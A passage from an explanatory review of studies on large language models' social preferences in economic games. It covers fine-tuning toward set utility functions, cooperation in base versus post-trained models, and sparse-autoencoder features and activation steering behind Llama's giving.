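| Guilt | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Envy | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| κ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Training clearly changed both models, but neither ended up with the function that produced its training data. The selfish version's guilt parameter was close to the human estimate of 0.24, and its κ moved away from the target. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to identify when a player expects others to act as it does, or that 400 examples were too few. They also warn that the fitted parameters only summarise behaviour under an assumed formula.

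The raw choices show the same problem. As intended, the selfish version never cooperated when it played second in the dilemma. But in the trust game it returned money 55% of the time, although keeping the money always paid more. In the ultimatum game it refused every 85–15 split, although accepting paid it 15 and refusing paid it only 10. Before it was trained to be selfish, GPT-4o accepted 54% of those offers.

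The moral version did not follow its utility function in a pricing game between two sellers. Two selfish sellers would each charge 1.47 in a single round, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Solving the published demand formula for two sellers with κ = 0.5 gives a price of about 1.71, which is higher than the selfish price because each seller also counts the profit it would make if its rival copied its price. The experiment had only three runs per condition, but when the prompt encouraged undercutting, the moral models often charged slightly less than even the selfish price.

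Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuned Llama stayed close to its target level of risk aversion, but they tested it on new questions of the same form as the training questions, whereas Lu and colleagues tested on a different game from the one used in training. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to apply a utility function in one kind of task but not everywhere.

### Base and post-trained models

Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's generosity may come from training it to be helpful and harmless. Comparing a model before and after such training could test this. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for seven families of open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

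Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. The table shows average cooperation when the models could see the last 40 rounds. In the donation game, a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit two others.

| Game and return | Base | Example answers | Preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, contributor gets back 80% | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Public goods, contributor gets back 40% | 57% | 34% | 31% |
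| Donation, others gain 2.4 times the cost | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Donation, others gain 1.1 times the cost | 54% | 13% | 9% |

Post-training lowered cooperation in these games, which counts against the idea that it generally makes models generous. But the base models weren't clearly generous. They donated 54% of the time whether the others gained 2.4 times the cost or barely more than it. Any linear player with reasonable precision would donate more often when the gain is larger. A rate near one half that doesn't change with the payoffs looks more like a random choice between two labels, so the fall after post-training could reflect higher precision as much as a higher b.

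Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, about 8 points after training on example answers, and about 11 points after the later stage. Post-training therefore also changed how the models reacted to their partners, which a single value of b can't represent.

Different kinds of post-training may have opposite effects. Lu and colleagues gave their games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained for reasoning. Both accepted ultimatum offers but otherwise almost never cooperated, whereas GPT-4o had cooperated in nearly every session as first player. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell whether the reasoning training caused the difference. None of Liu and colleagues' seven games is a dictator game. Running one on successive checkpoints of a single model would show more directly when the even split appears.

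### Features inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, searched the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for what causes it to give. They used two prompts for a 100-dollar dictator game that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Llama gave 49.1% of the money on average under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. It gave 46.4% with neither word, so nearly all of the difference comes from "selfish".

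As Llama reads a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few "features", which often correspond to recognisable themes. To find the features linked to giving, the researchers scored each one by

$$A_i = (h_{\text{generous}} - h_{\text{selfish}})\cdot d_i$$

where h is a layer's activity at the end of the prompt and $d_i$ is the direction of feature i. A large score means that the two prompts differ a lot along that feature. The selection then had three steps.

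1. Repeat the scoring for eight other pairs of prompts, with different sums of money, wordings or adjectives, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic".
2. Keep a feature only if it is among the 1,000 strongest in its layer for all nine pairs and its score always has the same sign.
3. Take the 2,048 remaining features with the largest average scores, about 0.02% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues also checked which standard test questions these features were active on. They labelled 328 of the features "System 2" because these were relatively more active on mathematics and logic, and 327 "System 1" because these were relatively more active on tasks such as judging sentiment or stereotypes.

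The causal test replaces the values of chosen features while leaving the prompt unchanged. Under the generous prompt, setting the System 2 features to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. The same swap lowered giving by 1.0 point for System 1 features and by 0.6 points for a random set of unclassified features. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt. This is good evidence that the System 2 features help cause the difference in giving, though their effect is much smaller than the 27-point gap between the prompts.

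The researchers then combined the System 1 and System 2 differences into a single direction, f, and added it to the model's activity under a prompt with no persona:

$$h' = h + k f$$

Positive values of k moved giving towards an even split, and negative values moved it towards zero. The same f also changed behaviour in other games. As investor in the trust game, Llama normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% at k = 1 and 2.8% at k = −1. Positive values of k also raised public goods contributions, ultimatum offers, and gifts in dictator games where the partner received 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar given.

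This transfer suggests that Llama uses some of the same internal features in several games. A lower b explains part of the pattern, but not the result for the ultimatum responder. Positive steering raised the minimum offer Llama would accept, whereas a player who cares more about the proposer's payoff has less reason to refuse an offer. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a move towards fairness, which would fit a stronger dislike of inequality.

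Steering may also just push answers towards half of the available money, which would usually mean a larger number in each of these games. The researchers' labels for the features don't rule this out, because their list of self-interested words includes "zero", "low" and "small", and their fairness list includes "50", "half" and "middle". It is also not very surprising that features active on mathematics questions affect a numerical answer.

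As a control, Zhang and colleagues steered Llama on three short numerical puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. This is some evidence that steering doesn't just push answers towards larger or smaller numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, whereas a player in the dictator game can choose any amount. A better control would be to have Llama divide points between meat and tomatoes, as Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 do. If steering also moved those answers towards an even split, it probably wouldn't be acting on the weight given to a partner.

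### What a change in b would look like

Choices between many pairs of fixed allocations could test whether an intervention acts like a change in b. Suppose it changes b by δ and leaves the precision λ alone. In the logit model for two options, the log-odds of choosing the first option then change by

$$\lambda\,\delta\,(\Delta x - \Delta y)$$

where Δx and Δy are again the first option's payoff advantages for the player and the partner. One number, λδ, must therefore account for the shift in every question.

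The next table compares three interventions on an invented player with b = 0.7 and λ = 0.1. The third leaves b unchanged and adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing an option with equal payoffs when the other option's payoffs are unequal.

| Choice, own payoff first | Before | b falls to 0.5 | Precision halves | Equal payoffs favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 40) over (50, 50) | 86% | 73% | 71% | 69% |
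| (45, 95) over (50, 50) | 73% | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| (60, 90) over (50, 100) | 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| (100, 100) over (20, 20) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | Over 99% |

Of the three interventions, only the lower b makes the player more willing to give up money for the partner's gain, as the choice between (45, 95) and (50, 50) shows. All three have nearly the same effect on the choice between (80, 40) and (50, 50), so a researcher who tested only that choice might conclude that each had made the player more generous.

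For Llama, a researcher could calculate the log-odds from the token probabilities at several steering strengths, estimate λδ from some questions and wordings, and use it to predict the shifts in others. The same test would work for a persona or a fine-tuned model.

A model that passed would behave as if the intervention had changed b, but it might still not calculate a weighted average. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the model's internal activity for the payoffs. Suppose the first option gives the partner 40, and the researcher replaces the model's internal activity for that number with activity from a prompt where the partner gets 60. If the model calculates the average, the log-odds of choosing that option should rise by 20λ(1 − b), as they would if the number in the original prompt were 60. Steering the model towards selfishness should then shrink this effect and increase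 the effect of making the same kind of swap for the model's own payoff.
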